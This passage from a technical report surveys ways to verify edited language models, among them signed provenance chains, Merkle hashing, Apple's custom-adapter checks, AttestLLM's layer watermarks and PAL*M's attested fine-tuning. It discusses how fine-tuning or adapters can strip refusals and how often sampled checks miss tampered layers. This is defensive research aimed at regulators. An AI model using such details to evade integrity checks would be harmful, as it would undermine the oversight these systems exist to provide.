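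A default check is hard to build because the program needs the identity of each model's expected signer. This is feasible for a catalogue with one publisher, such as Nvidia's. On a hub with millions of models from many uploaders, someone would have to maintain a list of who may sign each model, including everyone who modifies another developer's model.

### Linking an edited model to its original

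For a fully fine-tuned model, the regulator needs a record of how the new weights came from the old ones. The Coalition for Secure AI places such a record at the second of its three maturity levels, above basic signing. The third level adds detailed records of how developers built and tested a model, which an organisation can use software to check against its policies. The OMS tools work mainly at the first level, and in September 2025 support for signed records of a model's origin was still only planned.

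Intel researchers have built a prototype. In Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, every step that changes a model produces a signed record. The software hashes everything that goes into the step, such as the base model and the training data, and everything that comes out. It runs the step inside a TEE and signs the record with a key generated there. The record also contains the hash of the record for each verified input. For the hospital's model, it would look roughly like this:

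record 1 = signed [ H(base model), H(training data), H(edited model), details of the machine, H(record 0) ]

Record 0 is the developer's record for the base model. If anyone alters it later, its hash no longer matches the one in record 1, and the chain breaks. If the hospital then quantises the model, record 2 contains the hash of record 1, and so on. A public log stores the records with the expected hashes. A verifier first checks the signatures and hashes, then the details of each step, and then follows the chain back as far as its rules require.

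Spoczynski and colleagues tested Atlas on two fine-tuning jobs. One used BERT, a 2018 language model far smaller than the hospital's, and the other used models that rank search results. Recording added less than 8% to training time. Verification time grew in proportion to model size, and reusing earlier results and running checks in parallel cut it by up to half. The researchers call these tests preliminary and note that support for attesting graphics processors was still a problem.

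A chain like this could show the regulator that the hospital started from the developer's signed model and trained it once, on a dataset with a particular hash. Patients' letters would stay private, since the record contains only their hash. But the regulator can't tell from a hash whether the data was harmless, and even harmless data can weaken a model's refusals.

The design also suits a cloud provider better than a hospital with its own server, because Atlas leaves physical attacks on the hardware out of scope and the hospital has physical access to the machine. Use of Atlas is also voluntary. Regulators, hubs or customers could reject models that have no chain, but at least at first they would also reject many legitimate ones, because few base models come with records to link to.

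No agreed format yet covers the whole chain. An individual draft that Sharif submitted to the IETF proposes one covering every stage from training data through weight signing and quantisation to deployment and the model's outputs. Anyone may submit such a draft, and it has no official standing.

### Re-signing only the changed parts

Every edit requires new hashes and a new signature, and hashing large models can take so long that people are likely to skip the check. Gan and Ghodsi report that a model with 1.6 billion weights took up to 26 seconds to hash on an ordinary processor. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) estimates that a company with 10,000 model variants of 50 gigabytes each would need 50 to 100 hours to hash them one after another.

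Both pairs of researchers use Merkle trees, which let a signer update a model's hash without rehashing the whole model. The software cuts the model into blocks and hashes each one. It then joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until only one hash is left. This hash is called the root, and the signer signs it. If the hospital's 16-gigabyte model were divided into about a million blocks, its tree would be 20 levels high. When one block changes, the software recomputes only that block's hash and the 20 hashes above it, up to and including the root.

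How much this saves depends on the kind of edit. Full fine-tuning and quantisation change nearly every block, so the software has to hash everything again. An adapter needs no tree because it only adds one line to the manifest. The trees help most when someone retrains a few layers and freezes the rest. Gan and Ghodsi's system, Sentry, can produce a separate hash for each layer, so an auditor could confirm that the frozen layers are unchanged.

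The shortcut also works only for someone who knows which blocks changed. The hospital can reuse its old hashes because it made the edit itself. A regulator checking the model for the first time has to hash all of it, since an unreported change could be anywhere.

For complete checks, the researchers move the hashing to the graphics processor, which can work on thousands of blocks at once. The method that was fastest in most of Gan and Ghodsi's tests ran 11 to 269 times as fast as conventional signing software on the main processor. The top figure comes from SHA-3, a hash function that ordinary processors compute slowly. Modern processors have special instructions for SHA-256, the usual choice for OMS, so the speedup with that function was smaller, ranging from 1.1 to 30 times across their methods and models. The largest model they tested had 1.6 billion weights, about a fifth as many as the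 hospital's. Spoczynski and Melara report that the time to check a 100-gigabyte model fell from minutes to seconds.

Hashing on the graphics processor also narrows a security gap. Conventional software checks the model in main memory before copying it to the graphics processor, and an attacker could alter it on the way. Spoczynski and Melara also want the hardware to attest to the hash, but this depends on an Intel technology for extending a TEE to graphics processors, which they list as a future capability. Until it is available, the hospital's own software computes and reports the hash, and the regulator has to trust that the reported hash is genuine.

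## Apple's custom adapters for its on-device model

Anyone who downloads open weights can edit them, and a signature shows only who vouched for the result. A company that makes the device, the operating system and the model can control editing more tightly. Apple did this for about a year with the language model built into its phones, tablets, computers and headsets. It let app developers add adapters to the model under conditions it set, then ended the programme in 2026.

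The model has roughly 3 billion weights and handles short jobs such as summarising a text or picking out names, according to Apple (2025). Apple compressed most of the weights to 2 bits each, bringing the total to about 750 megabytes. Apps reach the model through the Foundation Models framework, which Apple introduced with its 2025 operating systems (OS 26). An app sends a prompt and receives an answer, while the weights remain part of the operating system. Apple said in a question-and-answer session, recorded in Gubarenko's *iOS 26*, that developers could not fine-tune the model. It presumably meant the original weights, because it already offered a toolkit for training adapters.

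### Training an adapter

Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training*, the toolkit's download page, describes the procedure. Developers needed a Mac with at least 32 gigabytes of memory or a Linux machine with graphics processors. A basic task required between 100 and 1,000 example prompts with desired answers, and a complex one required at least 5,000. The toolkit supplied a copy of the base model, code for LoRA training and a program that saved the result in Apple's own format. A finished adapter was about 160 megabytes, roughly a fifth the size of the compressed model.

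Apple advised developers to try better prompts first. They could consider an adapter if prompts did not give accurate or consistent enough results, or if the model needed expertise in a subject or had to follow a particular style, format or policy. An adapter could also give faster answers than long prompts, or replace a fine-tuned model on a server at lower cost. For example, an iPad app that drafts discharge letters in a hospital's house style would have been a reasonable candidate for an adapter.

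An adapter works only with the base model it was trained on, because it consists of corrections to that model's weights. When Apple updated the model, developers had to train their adapters again. The same app might therefore need different adapters on older and newer systems. Apple recommended keeping the adapters on a server, so that each device could download the one that matched its model.

### Five checks before an adapter ran

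Apple first checked the developer's account, allowing only members of the Apple Developer Program who had accepted the toolkit's terms to download the toolkit. When scwl reported a failed download in *Download link broken for Foundation Models Adaptor Training Toolkit*, Apple's support engineer suggested checking that the account had accepted the latest licence agreement.

The contract did set some conditions. The October 2025 licence for Apple's enterprise programme defined an adapter as something that fine-tunes the model for a purpose Apple's acceptable use requirements permit (Apple, 2025). Like Hugging Face's content policy, this definition depends on the editor's purpose. A clause collected in Law Insider's *Foundation Models Framework Clause Samples* required developers to maintain "reasonable guardrails" and keep their adapters compatible with the current model. These terms may no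 longer apply, since AppleMagazine reports that Apple reorganised the AI section of its developer licence around the time of its June 2026 conference.

The next requirement was the entitlement, a permission that Apple grants to a developer and that the operating system checks for in the signed app. Any member of the programme could train adapters and test them locally without one, but needed it to deploy an adapter in an app, so Apple controlled who could distribute an edited model. The entitlement showed that Apple had approved a developer's request. It belonged to the app, and the adapter was delivered separately, so a developer could presumably replace the adapter later under the same permission.

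The third check concerned the package. Apple told developers not to change the toolkit's export code, because the result had to match what the framework expected. Developers who wanted Apple to host the adapter then wrapped it in a second package and uploaded it. In *Apple managed asset pack for FoundationModels adapter on Testflight does not download*, cyberrelay first made this second package with a general-purpose tool. It uploaded successfully, but the test phone never began to download it. The correct tool then produced a package that Apple's upload system rejected because one field in the accompanying list of settings had an invalid value. The upload succeeded after cyberrelay corrected the field by hand. The correction did not change the adapter's weights, so this check verified the packaging and not the model.

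When an app loaded the adapter, the framework checked that it matched the base model on the device. Two posts from August 2025 on Apple's developer forum describe how this worked in a test version of the toolkit. The toolkit contained a fixed 40-digit hexadecimal value, which the export program copied into the adapter's description. The framework compared this value with the one for the device's model and reported an error if they differed. The value identified the base model the adapter was made for. The posts call it a signature, but it was not a digital signature of the adapter. Every adapter from that version of the toolkit received the same value, so two adapters with opposite effects on the model's refusals would both have matched.

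Package names also seem to have included the start of this value, perhaps so that a device could find the right download. In *Adapter Problem*, alex_und3r describes a package whose name ends in 9799725, the first seven characters of the toolkit's fixed value.

Like secure boot, the check that an adapter matched the base model blocked mismatches on the device but gave outsiders no evidence of what the device had loaded.

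Apple's guardrails were the last check and the only one that dealt with content. *SystemLanguageModel*, Apple's documentation for the built-in model, describes them as controls that flag sensitive content in the model's input and output. WWDC Notes' *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models*, a summary of a 2025 Apple talk, lists them as one of several safety layers, along with the developer's instructions to the model and limits on what users can enter. According to *Foundation Models Custom Adapter Reference*, an independent guide, a developer passed the adapter and the guardrails to the framework as separate settings. Training an adapter therefore did not change the guardrails.

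The model's weights also produce refusals, and a forum thread called *Foundation Models* shows that these can occur separately from guardrail violations. The developer of a health app used the model to summarise users' glucose readings and menstrual cycles. The app had worked on OS 26, but on a test version of OS 27 the model refused every prompt, although the developer had changed neither the device nor the code. The app received the error for a refusal by the model, which is different from the error for a guardrail violation.

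An adapter can weaken the refusals trained into a model's weights, as LoRA training did to the Llama model that Cao and colleagues tested. Apple's guardrails could have caught some of the harmful answers that followed, but only those that the filters flagged as sensitive. Apple also has a reason not to make the filters too strict, because false alarms make apps less useful. In *What's new in the Foundation Models framework*, Hornberger and Li (2026) told developers at Apple's annual conference that the company had reduced false positives in OS 26.4 and made further changes in OS 27.

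### Who tested the edited model

Apple left the testing to developers. On its toolkit page, it told them to design an evaluation for their own use and apply it to each adapter for each version of the model. It added, "Be sure to also evaluate your adapter for AI safety." On that page, Apple set no pass mark and did not ask developers to submit their results. Its training data format had special fields meant to improve safety, but developers chose the examples.

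Apps that used the model also had to meet Apple's App Review Guidelines and the acceptable use requirements, according to the answers Gubarenko recorded. An Apple reviewer trying an app might have noticed an alarming reply, but a few minutes of use would reveal little about how the app's model responds to hundreds of harmful requests. No public evidence shows that Apple tested how developers' adapters behaved before they reached users.

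Apple tested adapters it had trained for its own features. One of these features creates a calendar event from a photograph of a flyer. Apple collected photographs of flyers taken from different angles and in different settings, and checked whether the model extracted the date and location correctly. Apple could design this test because it knew what the feature was for. To do the same for other companies' adapters, it would have had to understand each app's purpose and repeat the work whenever the base model changed. A general test of refusals would have been easier to standardise, since Apple could have put the same harmful requests to every adapter.

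There is a case for leaving this out, since the model was small and Apple's filters stayed in place. Apple did not design it as a chatbot for general knowledge, and the notes on the 2025 talk advise against using it for facts, mathematics or code. A version without refusals would be far less useful to a criminal than an edited GLM-5.3. But a small model needs no expert knowledge to encourage a distressed user to hurt themselves, and an app for patients would need testing for that.

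The programme shows that a platform owner can restrict who distributes edits, and keep a guardrail outside the edit, without verifying how the edited model behaves. Suppose the hospital had trained two adapters on different sets of letters, and only one had kept the model's refusals. Both would have had the same account, entitlement, format and base model. Only the guardrails could have treated them differently, and only after the filters flagged something a user had requested or received.

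Apple's requirement that each adapter exactly match its base model did have one safety benefit. A test of an adapter covers the adapter and base model together, so the result may not hold if either changes. The requirement prevented an adapter that a developer had tested with one base model from running on another without anyone noticing.

Apps that used the built-in model without an adapter had no such protection. In Apple's *Machine Learning & AI Group Lab* (2026), a session in which engineers answered developers' questions, someone asked whether an app could detect a change in the model by reading a version identifier. The engineers recommended checking the operating system version, since the on-device model changes only when the system does, and rerunning evaluations after each update. A regulator could therefore use the system version as a rough substitute for a hash of Apple's model,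 provided it trusts Apple to change the model only when the system version changes.

### The end of the programme

Apple announced at its June 2026 conference that it would stop supporting custom adapters from OS 27. In the forum thread *Adapter Training Toolkit*, a developer whose apps relied on them asked whether a new toolkit was planned. Apple replied that month, "Sorry, we're no longer supporting adapters as of OS 27." According to the toolkit's download page, version 26.0.0 is the last release and does not work with OS 27 or later.

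Apple gave no reason in its forum replies. Hornberger and Li present a rebuilt on-device model in their overview of the new framework but do not mention custom adapters. In its answer to alex_und3r, Apple suggested using the base model or supplying a separate model through Core ML or Core AI, its two systems for running developers' own models.

The decision meant that an operating system update could remove an edit that a developer's app depended on. It also shows how much control a platform owner has over the edits it allows. Apple could end support for every custom adapter in the next version of its system, whereas Z.ai cannot withdraw the copies of GLM-5.3 that people have downloaded. The last toolkit does still support devices that stay on OS 26.

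### Other models in OS 27

Hornberger and Li explain that OS 27 gives apps a common interface to language models, so a developer can use the same code with Apple's on-device model, its larger server model, or a model from another source. Anthropic and Google are publishing packages that connect the interface to their server models. Apple is releasing the code for two more connections, one for running local models through Core AI and the other for running them through MLX, its open-source machine-learning software.

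A developer can therefore take an open-weight model, fine-tune it and put it in an app. In the question-and-answer session, the engineers suggested keeping such models below about 2 gigabytes on iPhones. They thought a language model with perhaps 6 billion weights, twice as many as Apple's 2025 model, might just fit at 2 bits per weight. Macs can run much larger models.

This gives developers more freedom than the adapter programme did, because they can change any weight and decide when to update the model. The hospital could sign all of its model's files, test them, and keep using them unchanged after Apple updates the operating system. Its test result would stay valid longer than a result for an adapter, which it would have to retrain for each new base model.

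The developer also takes on work that Apple used to do, because they have to add filters to any model that comes without them. Apple documents its guardrails as a setting of its own on-device model, and Hornberger and Li describe no equivalent for models that developers bring themselves. The interface determines only how an app communicates with a model, so it would work just as well with a model that someone had modified to remove its refusals.

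Apps could already include their own models through Core ML before Apple introduced the new interface in 2026, so the entitlement restricted only edits to Apple's model. A developer whom Apple turned down could have shipped a different model, and the new interface mainly makes that easier.

OS 27 also includes a framework for evaluating AI features. The engineers say it works for any system with some randomness, as long as the developer can score each result as a number or a yes-or-no answer. A developer could use it to count how often an edited model refuses harmful requests. But the framework's report appears in the developer's own programming software, and a regulator who received a copy would still need proof that it described the model in the app.

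Apple does offer outside checks on how its servers handle users' prompts. Hornberger and Li say that the servers never store them and that independent researchers can verify this. But a server that stores no prompts could still run a model that answers every harmful request.

### Android and Windows

Google and Microsoft also build small language models into their systems. In 2025, Google offered Android developers ready-made functions for its Gemini Nano model, such as summarising and proofreading, with adapters that Google had trained itself. The same year, Microsoft announced a preview that let developers train their own LoRA adapters for Phi Silica, the model built into its Copilot+ PCs.

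Google's approach makes verification easier, since a company that trains every adapter can test each one before release and publish its hash as a reference value. Microsoft faced the same difficulty as Apple, because only the developers who trained the adapters knew what had gone into them.

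## Checking a device's model while it runs

Apple's framework compared an adapter with the base model when an app loaded the adapter. Such a check doesn't cover what happens afterwards, when the model may run for hours. Measured boot usually stops even earlier. It records the firmware and operating system as the machine starts, but a multi-gigabyte model loads later, when an app needs it. The boot record therefore contains nothing about the weights unless a later program adds their hash, as the server software in *Attestable Audit* (2026) does.

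Apple builds small models into its systems for single tasks, such as filtering text messages. The system verifies a seal over the model files at start-up. In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) looked for checks of the weights after that and observed none. An ordinary app can't alter the files, so this gap matters mainly when someone has gained deeper control of the device.

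Repeating a check shortens the periods in which a change could go unnoticed but doesn't eliminate them. De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon (2020) point out in *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* that attestation describes a device only at the time of each check. (TOCTOU stands for "time of check, time of use".) They designed a small piece of hardware that records when the program memory last changed and adds this to the evidence. If the last change came before the previous successful check, the verifier knows that the same program stayed in place between the two checks. They built this for microcontrollers with about 64 kilobytes of memory, whereas a 4-gigabyte language model is more than 60,000 times that size.

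### A fingerprint in the weights

*DeepAttest* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2019) instead hides a device-specific fingerprint in the model's weights. The device maker briefly fine-tunes the model with an extra training goal that pushes averages of the weights in a chosen layer towards a secret pattern. On the device, the TEE loads a copy of that layer, recovers the pattern and compares it with a stored version. The model may run only if every bit matches. The TEE checks again at regular intervals and whenever the operating system reports a change to the model's memory.

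In *Intellectual Property Protection of Deep Learning Systems via Hardware/Software Co-design*, Chen, Fu and colleagues tested four image-recognition models, ranging from 1.3 to 277 megabytes. On an Intel processor, one check per 100 images added an average of 7.2% to the time per image and 4.1% to the energy. Their aim was commercial, since customers would have to buy marked models from the device maker to use the device at all. The scheme depends on a secure trusted execution environment (TEE), and they acknowledge that known weaknesses in TEEs could expose the fingerprint or disturb the timer.

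### How AttestLLM works

*AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) extended this idea to language models with 1 billion to 15 billion weights, running on the Arm processors found in most phones. The main obstacle was memory, because Arm's TEE, TrustZone, provides only 10 to 32 megabytes of secure memory on such devices. A Llama model with 8 billion weights, quantised to 4 gigabytes, has 32 layers of roughly 125 megabytes each, so a single layer would not fit.

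Device makers have good reasons not to reserve more memory for TrustZone. According to *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), TrustZone can protect only eight regions of memory, each of which must be unbroken. Devices usually reserve these regions at start-up, because finding a long free stretch later takes time. Other apps can't use the reserved memory, even when the model is idle.

AttestLLM avoids loading the whole model by giving each layer its own watermark, a hidden pattern that the TEE can check separately. Before shipping the device, the vendor runs a set of secret example sentences through the model. It saves the activations, which are the intermediate numbers that each layer passes to the next. It then adjusts each layer slightly, so that the layer's output on these examples encodes a secret string of bits. For layer i, the adjustment minimises

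L = |Wᵢ(M′ᵢ(Aᵢ₋₁)) − Bᵢ| + α‖M′ᵢ − Mᵢ‖²

Here Aᵢ₋₁ is the saved input to the layer, Mᵢ is the original layer and M′ᵢ is the watermarked one. The secret matrix Wᵢ converts the layer's output into bits, and Bᵢ is the secret bit string this should produce. The first term shrinks as the decoded bits approach Bᵢ. The second grows as the watermarked layer moves away from the original, which limits the damage to the model. The constant α sets the balance between the two terms.

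The watermark averages 20 bits per layer. Layers with higher peak activations get fewer bits, because changes to them are more likely to harm the model. If two layers shared 40 bits and one had three times the other's peak activation, that layer would get 10 bits and the other 30.

Quantisation can damage the watermark, so the vendor embeds it before quantising and repairs it afterwards. The repair step tries small random changes to the quantised weights and moves in the direction that improves the match. Zhang and colleagues skipped the repair in a test on the smallest Llama model. About 97% of the bits survived quantisation, but two of the 16 layers failed the check, which would have blocked the model.

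With the default settings, the check on the device works as follows.

1. After every 100 tokens of output, a timer in the TEE requests a check.
2. The TEE picks a few layers at random, and the device copies them into secure memory.
3. The TEE decrypts the saved activations, runs each chosen layer on them and decodes the bits.
4. If every bit matches, the model keeps running. If any bit is wrong, the TEE raises an alarm and forces the device to reset.

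The saved activations make the third step practical because the TEE would otherwise have to run all the earlier layers to produce the input for the layer it checks.

The chosen layers still need more memory than TrustZone normally offers, so the researchers used a 512-megabyte enclave created by pKVM, Android's hypervisor (software beneath the operating system that keeps virtual machines apart). Google reports that pKVM has achieved level 5 certification under SESIP, a security evaluation scheme for connected devices, and names AI models that handle very personal data as a future use. To save time, one processor thread copies layers into the enclave while three others check the layers already there.

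### The chance of catching a change

If someone has changed only a few layers, a check misses the change whenever it samples none of them. Suppose the model has N layers, of which someone has changed t, and each round samples k. Zhang and colleagues give the chance that the change goes unnoticed for r rounds as

P(unnoticed) = [C(N − t, k) / C(N, k)]ʳ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n.

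The researchers sampled four of the Llama model's 32 layers per round. If someone has changed four layers, 28 remain intact. The chance that all four sampled layers are intact is 28/32 × 27/31 × 26/30 × 25/29, or about 0.57, so one round detects the change about 43% of the time. The chance of missing it ten times in a row is 0.57 to the tenth power, or about 0.4%, so ten rounds detect it more than 99% of the time. The table applies the formula to other numbers of changed layers.

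| Layers changed, out of 32 | Detected in one round | Detected within ten rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 12.5% | 73.7% |
| 2 | 23.8% | 93.4% |
| 4 | 43.1% | 99.6% |
| 8 | 70.5% | over 99.9% |

Ten rounds cover 1,000 tokens, or about 750 English words. With four changed layers, the model would produce about 230 tokens on average before the TEE detected the change, enough for a complete answer to a harmful request. The researchers suggest checking every 50 tokens for sensitive uses and every 200 to 500 where speed matters more. At one check per 500 tokens, the chance of detecting the four changed layers within 1,000 tokens would fall to 68%.

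The formula assumes that a changed layer always fails its check. To test this, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the watermarked 8-billion-weight Llama on ToxicChat, a collection of user conversations for research on toxic content. Only the changed layers failed when they changed four, and all 32 failed when they changed every layer.

A hash would be stricter than the watermark. The watermark depends on a layer's output for certain examples, so a small enough change might leave all its bits intact. Hashing the sampled layers inside the TEE seems an obvious alternative, but the comparison did not include it.

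### Accuracy, speed and energy

Zhang and colleagues tested six models: Llama 3 with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights, Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion, and Phi-4 with 15 billion. They quantised each to 4 and to 8 bits. The check recovered every watermark bit from all 12 versions. Versions without a watermark matched 56% to 81% of the bits by chance, but none of their layers passed the check.

The watermark had little effect on quality. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose by an average of 0.62% at 4 bits and 0.07% at 8 bits. Average accuracy on four language tests shifted by at most 0.15%. The researchers did not measure refusals. This is a significant omission for a safety regulator because embedding the watermark is a form of fine-tuning, and Cao and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data often weakened refusals. The penalty for moving away from the original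 weights may prevent this.

The researchers compared AttestLLM's speed and energy use with those of a method that runs the whole model inside the TEE, one piece at a time. The table shows how much more time and energy each method took, on average, than an unprotected model.

| Method | Added time per token, 4-bit | Added time per token, 8-bit | Added energy, 4-bit | Added energy, 8-bit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
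| AttestLLM | 9.3% | 8.3% | 7.3% | 7.0% |
| Whole model in the TEE | 472.8% | 626.3% | 87.8% | 247.2% |

Zhang and colleagues summarise this as 62 times less added time and 30 times less added energy. The averages in the table support the first figure but give a ratio of about 23 for energy, so the 30 may be an average of the individual models' ratios. The researchers did not measure AttestLLM against DeepAttest, which was built for Intel's TEE.

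Newer systems can run the whole model in the TEE with much less slowdown. Wang and colleagues move memory into TrustZone as the model needs it and let the TEE use the device's neural processing unit (NPU), a processor for AI calculations. This slowed text generation by 1.3% to 4.9% on average, depending on the model and test, and lengthened the wait for the first token by 5.2% to 28.3%. *FlexServe* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also gave the TEE access to the NPU, and reduced generation speed by about 3%. The test setups differed, so the percentages are not strictly comparable, but AttestLLM no longer has a clear speed advantage over protecting the entire model.

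### Evidence for someone outside the device

Zhang and colleagues designed AttestLLM to protect device vendors against resellers who replace the installed model before the customer receives the device. Such a replacement could damage the vendor's reputation and expose users to unsafe behaviour. If the hospital bought tablets with AttestLLM and its regulator had tested the vendor's model, the system would help keep that model on every tablet.

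The regulator would have no direct evidence of this. *AEX* (2026), a proposal for signing records of requests to AI services, groups AttestLLM with methods that establish what code or model actually ran. But AttestLLM uses the result on the device to allow or block the model, and its researchers describe no signed report that an outsider could check. In this, it resembles secure boot more than remote attestation.

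AttestLLM also trusts the operating system. The TEE checks only the layers it receives, so the hypervisor has to confirm that these are the layers producing the text. It does this by tracking the memory that the operating system assigns to the model. If someone has taken over the operating system, its information about that memory may be false. Trusting the operating system may be reasonable when the suspect is a reseller and secure boot has verified the system's files, but it is harder to justify when the suspect is the owner, who may have full administrative rights.

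Wu and colleagues trust the operating system's kernel only at start-up. An attacker could take control of it later, so their system keeps the model's memory out of the kernel's reach. The system can also sign a statement containing the hashes of a request and its response, which lets a remote party check that the response came from the protected model and has not changed since. This gives the regulator evidence about individual responses, as long as the regulator knows which weights the TEE loaded. Like Atlas, the system doesn't protect against physical attacks.

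*VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) produces similar evidence on cheap microcontrollers, such as those in medical sensors. The device proves that a particular program and model ran to completion on a genuine sensor reading and produced the reported result, without the verifier needing to see the reading. For example, a heart monitor could prove that its approved model had flagged an abnormal rhythm without revealing the patient's heart trace. The protection added 0.83 milliseconds, or 0.07%, to the running time. The models are far smaller than a language model because these chips have only tens of kilobytes of secure memory.

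In *SILK*, Qi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) propose a circuit between the memory and the AI processor that checks all the weights, rather than a sample, every time the processor reads them. They hide the check codes in the last bits of the quantised weights, so the device has little extra data to fetch. The processor can start calculating before a check is complete, but the circuit holds back the results until it is. In tests of the circuit design with a model of half a billion weights, the checks added 0.41% to the time for reading the weights, compared with 1.95% for a conventional design that stores the codes separately. Perplexity rose by less than 0.4% on average. Unlike AttestLLM, SILK would need new hardware in every device. It also accepts any model that carries valid codes, and the researchers exclude harmful but authorised models from the scope of their work.

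### Why AttestLLM cannot approve an edit

AttestLLM treats every edit as tampering. An adapter leaves the original layers and their watermarks intact, so sampling layers would not reveal it. Zhang and colleagues therefore list adding a LoRA adapter as an attack and rely on the hypervisor to block the model when its memory changes. They describe this protection but report no test of it. If it works as intended, the hypervisor would block a model with the hospital's adapter for discharge letters, just as it would block one with an adapter that removed every refusal.

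Fully fine-tuning the model for discharge letters would probably break the watermarks, as training on ToxicChat did. Quantising it further could break them too, judging by the two layers that failed when the researchers skipped the repair step. The vendor could approve such an edit by embedding a new watermark in the hospital's model, but the hospital would have to give the vendor its weights. The new watermark would show that the vendor had processed the model, much as a signature would. Any safety test would have to come after the embedding, which changes the weights again.

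The watermark might be more useful for tracing where an edited model came from. After full fine-tuning on ToxicChat, about 85% of its bits remained, compared with the 68% that matched by chance in the same model without a watermark. A verifier might be able to use that difference to recognise an edited copy of the vendor's model. The result comes from only one training run, and Zhang and colleagues do not propose this use.

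A system's checks can also cover an adapter. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) describes a server prototype that does this for a model with 0.6 billion weights. Inside a TEE, the software hashes the base weights, tokenizer, settings and adapter, and compares each hash with an expected value. It then loads the same bytes from memory without reopening the files, so nobody can swap a file between the check and loading. It also checks that the adapter has the right dimensions, numerical type and scale for the base model.

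A tablet with a similar check could run the hospital's adapter and reject any other. The vendor or regulator would first have to approve that adapter and could not base that decision on its hash and dimensions.

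## Attesting how a model was fine-tuned

A verifier that recognises models only by their hashes has to approve every edit separately. Engineers had the same problem earlier with ordinary software. Each security update changes an operating system's files, so the updated machine no longer matches the verifier's list of approved hashes, although it is probably safer.

### From exact files to properties

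In 2004, Sadeghi and Stüble argued in *Property-based attestation for computing platforms* that a verifier cares about a system's behaviour, not the exact files that produce it. Haldar, Chandra and Franz made a similar case that year in *Semantic Remote Attestation*, and suggested that a trusted virtual machine could attest to the behaviour of the programs it runs.

*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield et al., 2026) summarises how property attestation usually works. The machine still sends a signed hash, but a trusted authority supplies the list of hashes of software with the desired property. When a vendor ships an update, the authority examines it and adds its hash to the list, so the verifier's rule stays the same. The authority still has to examine every version, which would be slow and intrusive for a hospital's private model.

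Duddu and colleagues brought property attestation to machine learning in 2024 with Laminator, which attests the process that produced a model. *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations*, a talk by Asokan, one of Laminator's designers, starts from the "model cards" in which developers describe how they trained and tested a model. Readers normally have to take the developer's word for these descriptions. Laminator runs the training or the test inside Intel SGX, a TEE that protects a single program. It hashes all inputs and outputs, and the hardware signs the hashes. A reader can then check that a particular dataset and settings produced the model.

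The designers tested Laminator on small classifiers for census records, photographs of faces and film reviews. Attestation added at most 0.32% to training time and about 2% to the time needed to compute statistics about a dataset. But SGX covers only the main processor, and a large language model needs a graphics processor to train at a reasonable speed.

### How PAL\*M records an edit

PAL\*M, from the same research group, extends the method to language models. It uses Intel TDX, which protects a whole virtual machine, together with Nvidia's H100 graphics processor. If the hospital's server had this hardware, an edit would work like this:

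1. The server starts a virtual machine that contains the PAL\*M software. Intel's TDX module hashes the software before it runs, and the virtual machine sets up a secure channel to the graphics processor.
2. The hospital requests an operation, such as fine-tuning. The request names the inputs and includes a challenge, which can be a timestamp.
3. The virtual machine reads the inputs from disk into protected memory and hashes them there.
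4. It trains the model and collects a signed statement of the graphics processor's firmware and settings.
5. It hashes the edited model.
6. It puts the operation, the challenge and all the hashes into a report. The processor authenticates the report with a secret key, and a separate Intel program checks this and signs the final evidence.
7. The hospital sends the evidence to the regulator, which checks the signature, the timestamp, the hash of the PAL\*M software and the statement about the graphics processor. It then compares the input hashes with its reference values.

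The regulator doesn't have to be present during the training, and any number of other verifiers can check the same evidence later.

Chantasantitam and colleagues define exactly what the evidence must contain when someone changes a model's weights. In slightly simplified notation, where square brackets mark items that only some changes need:

edited model = Change(base model, tokenizer, settings, [adapter, dataset])

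evidence = H(edited model), H(base model), H(tokenizer), H(settings), H(type of change), [H(adapter), H(dataset), statement from the graphics processor]

The attested software uses the type of change to choose which function to run from a fixed list. The hospital therefore can't run one kind of edit and report another, such as fine-tuning the model but reporting a quantisation.

With PAL\*M, no outsider needs to know the hash of the edited weights in advance. The regulator needs reference values only for the starting materials and the software, and the developer can supply the hash of the base model. The evidence then shows that the new hash belongs to the weights produced from those materials with that software.

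Pieces of evidence can also form a chain. If the hospital fine-tunes the model and then quantises it, the output hash from the first step should match the input hash in the second. Atlas, Intel's prototype for recording a model's history, links steps in a similar way, but Chantasantitam and colleagues point out that Atlas leaves the graphics processor outside the protected area.

### Hashing a shuffled dataset

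Training data can be too large for protected memory. The usual software leaves the dataset on disk and reads each record when training needs it, a method called memory mapping. In PAL\*M's threat model, an attacker may control the disk. If the software hashed the whole file before training and read it again during training, the attacker could swap records between the two reads.

PAL\*M closes this gap by hashing each record at the moment of use. But training usually uses records in random order, and an ordinary running hash, like the register in measured boot, depends on that order. Two honest runs on the same letters would then produce different hashes, and neither would match a reference value.

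The researchers therefore use a multiset hash, which gives the same result in any order. It turns each record into a large number and multiplies the numbers together, keeping only the remainder after division by a large prime q:

H(dataset) = h(d₁ || 1) × h(d₂ || 2) × … × h(dₙ || n) mod q

Suppose three letters give the numbers 7, 12 and 30, and q is 101. Their product is 2,520, which leaves a remainder of 96 when divided by q. Multiplying the numbers in a different order gives the same remainder. If someone replaces the second letter with one that gives 13, the remainder becomes 3. PAL\*M uses a 2,048-bit prime for q, so nobody can realistically find a different set of letters with the same remainder.

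Each record dᵢ also includes its position in the dataset. Otherwise, an attacker could supply record 5 when the software requests record 2, and supply record 2 later. The product would be the same, but the attacker would have chosen the training order, which can affect the resulting model.

The method works only when a job reads every record exactly once. For jobs that use part of a dataset, Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest a Merkle tree. Because a published reference value is likely to be an ordinary hash, they also provide an operation that computes a dataset's ordinary hash and multiset hash and attests that both come from the same data.

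### What the measurements cost

The researchers used LoRA to fine-tune Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, Google's Gemma-3-4B and Microsoft's Phi-4-Mini on about 52,000 pairs of instructions and responses. They also timed other jobs. The table compares each job with the same job run without PAL\*M on the same TDX machine, so the increases exclude the overhead of TDX itself. Any dataset stays on disk in these measurements.

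| Job | Without PAL\*M | With PAL\*M | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
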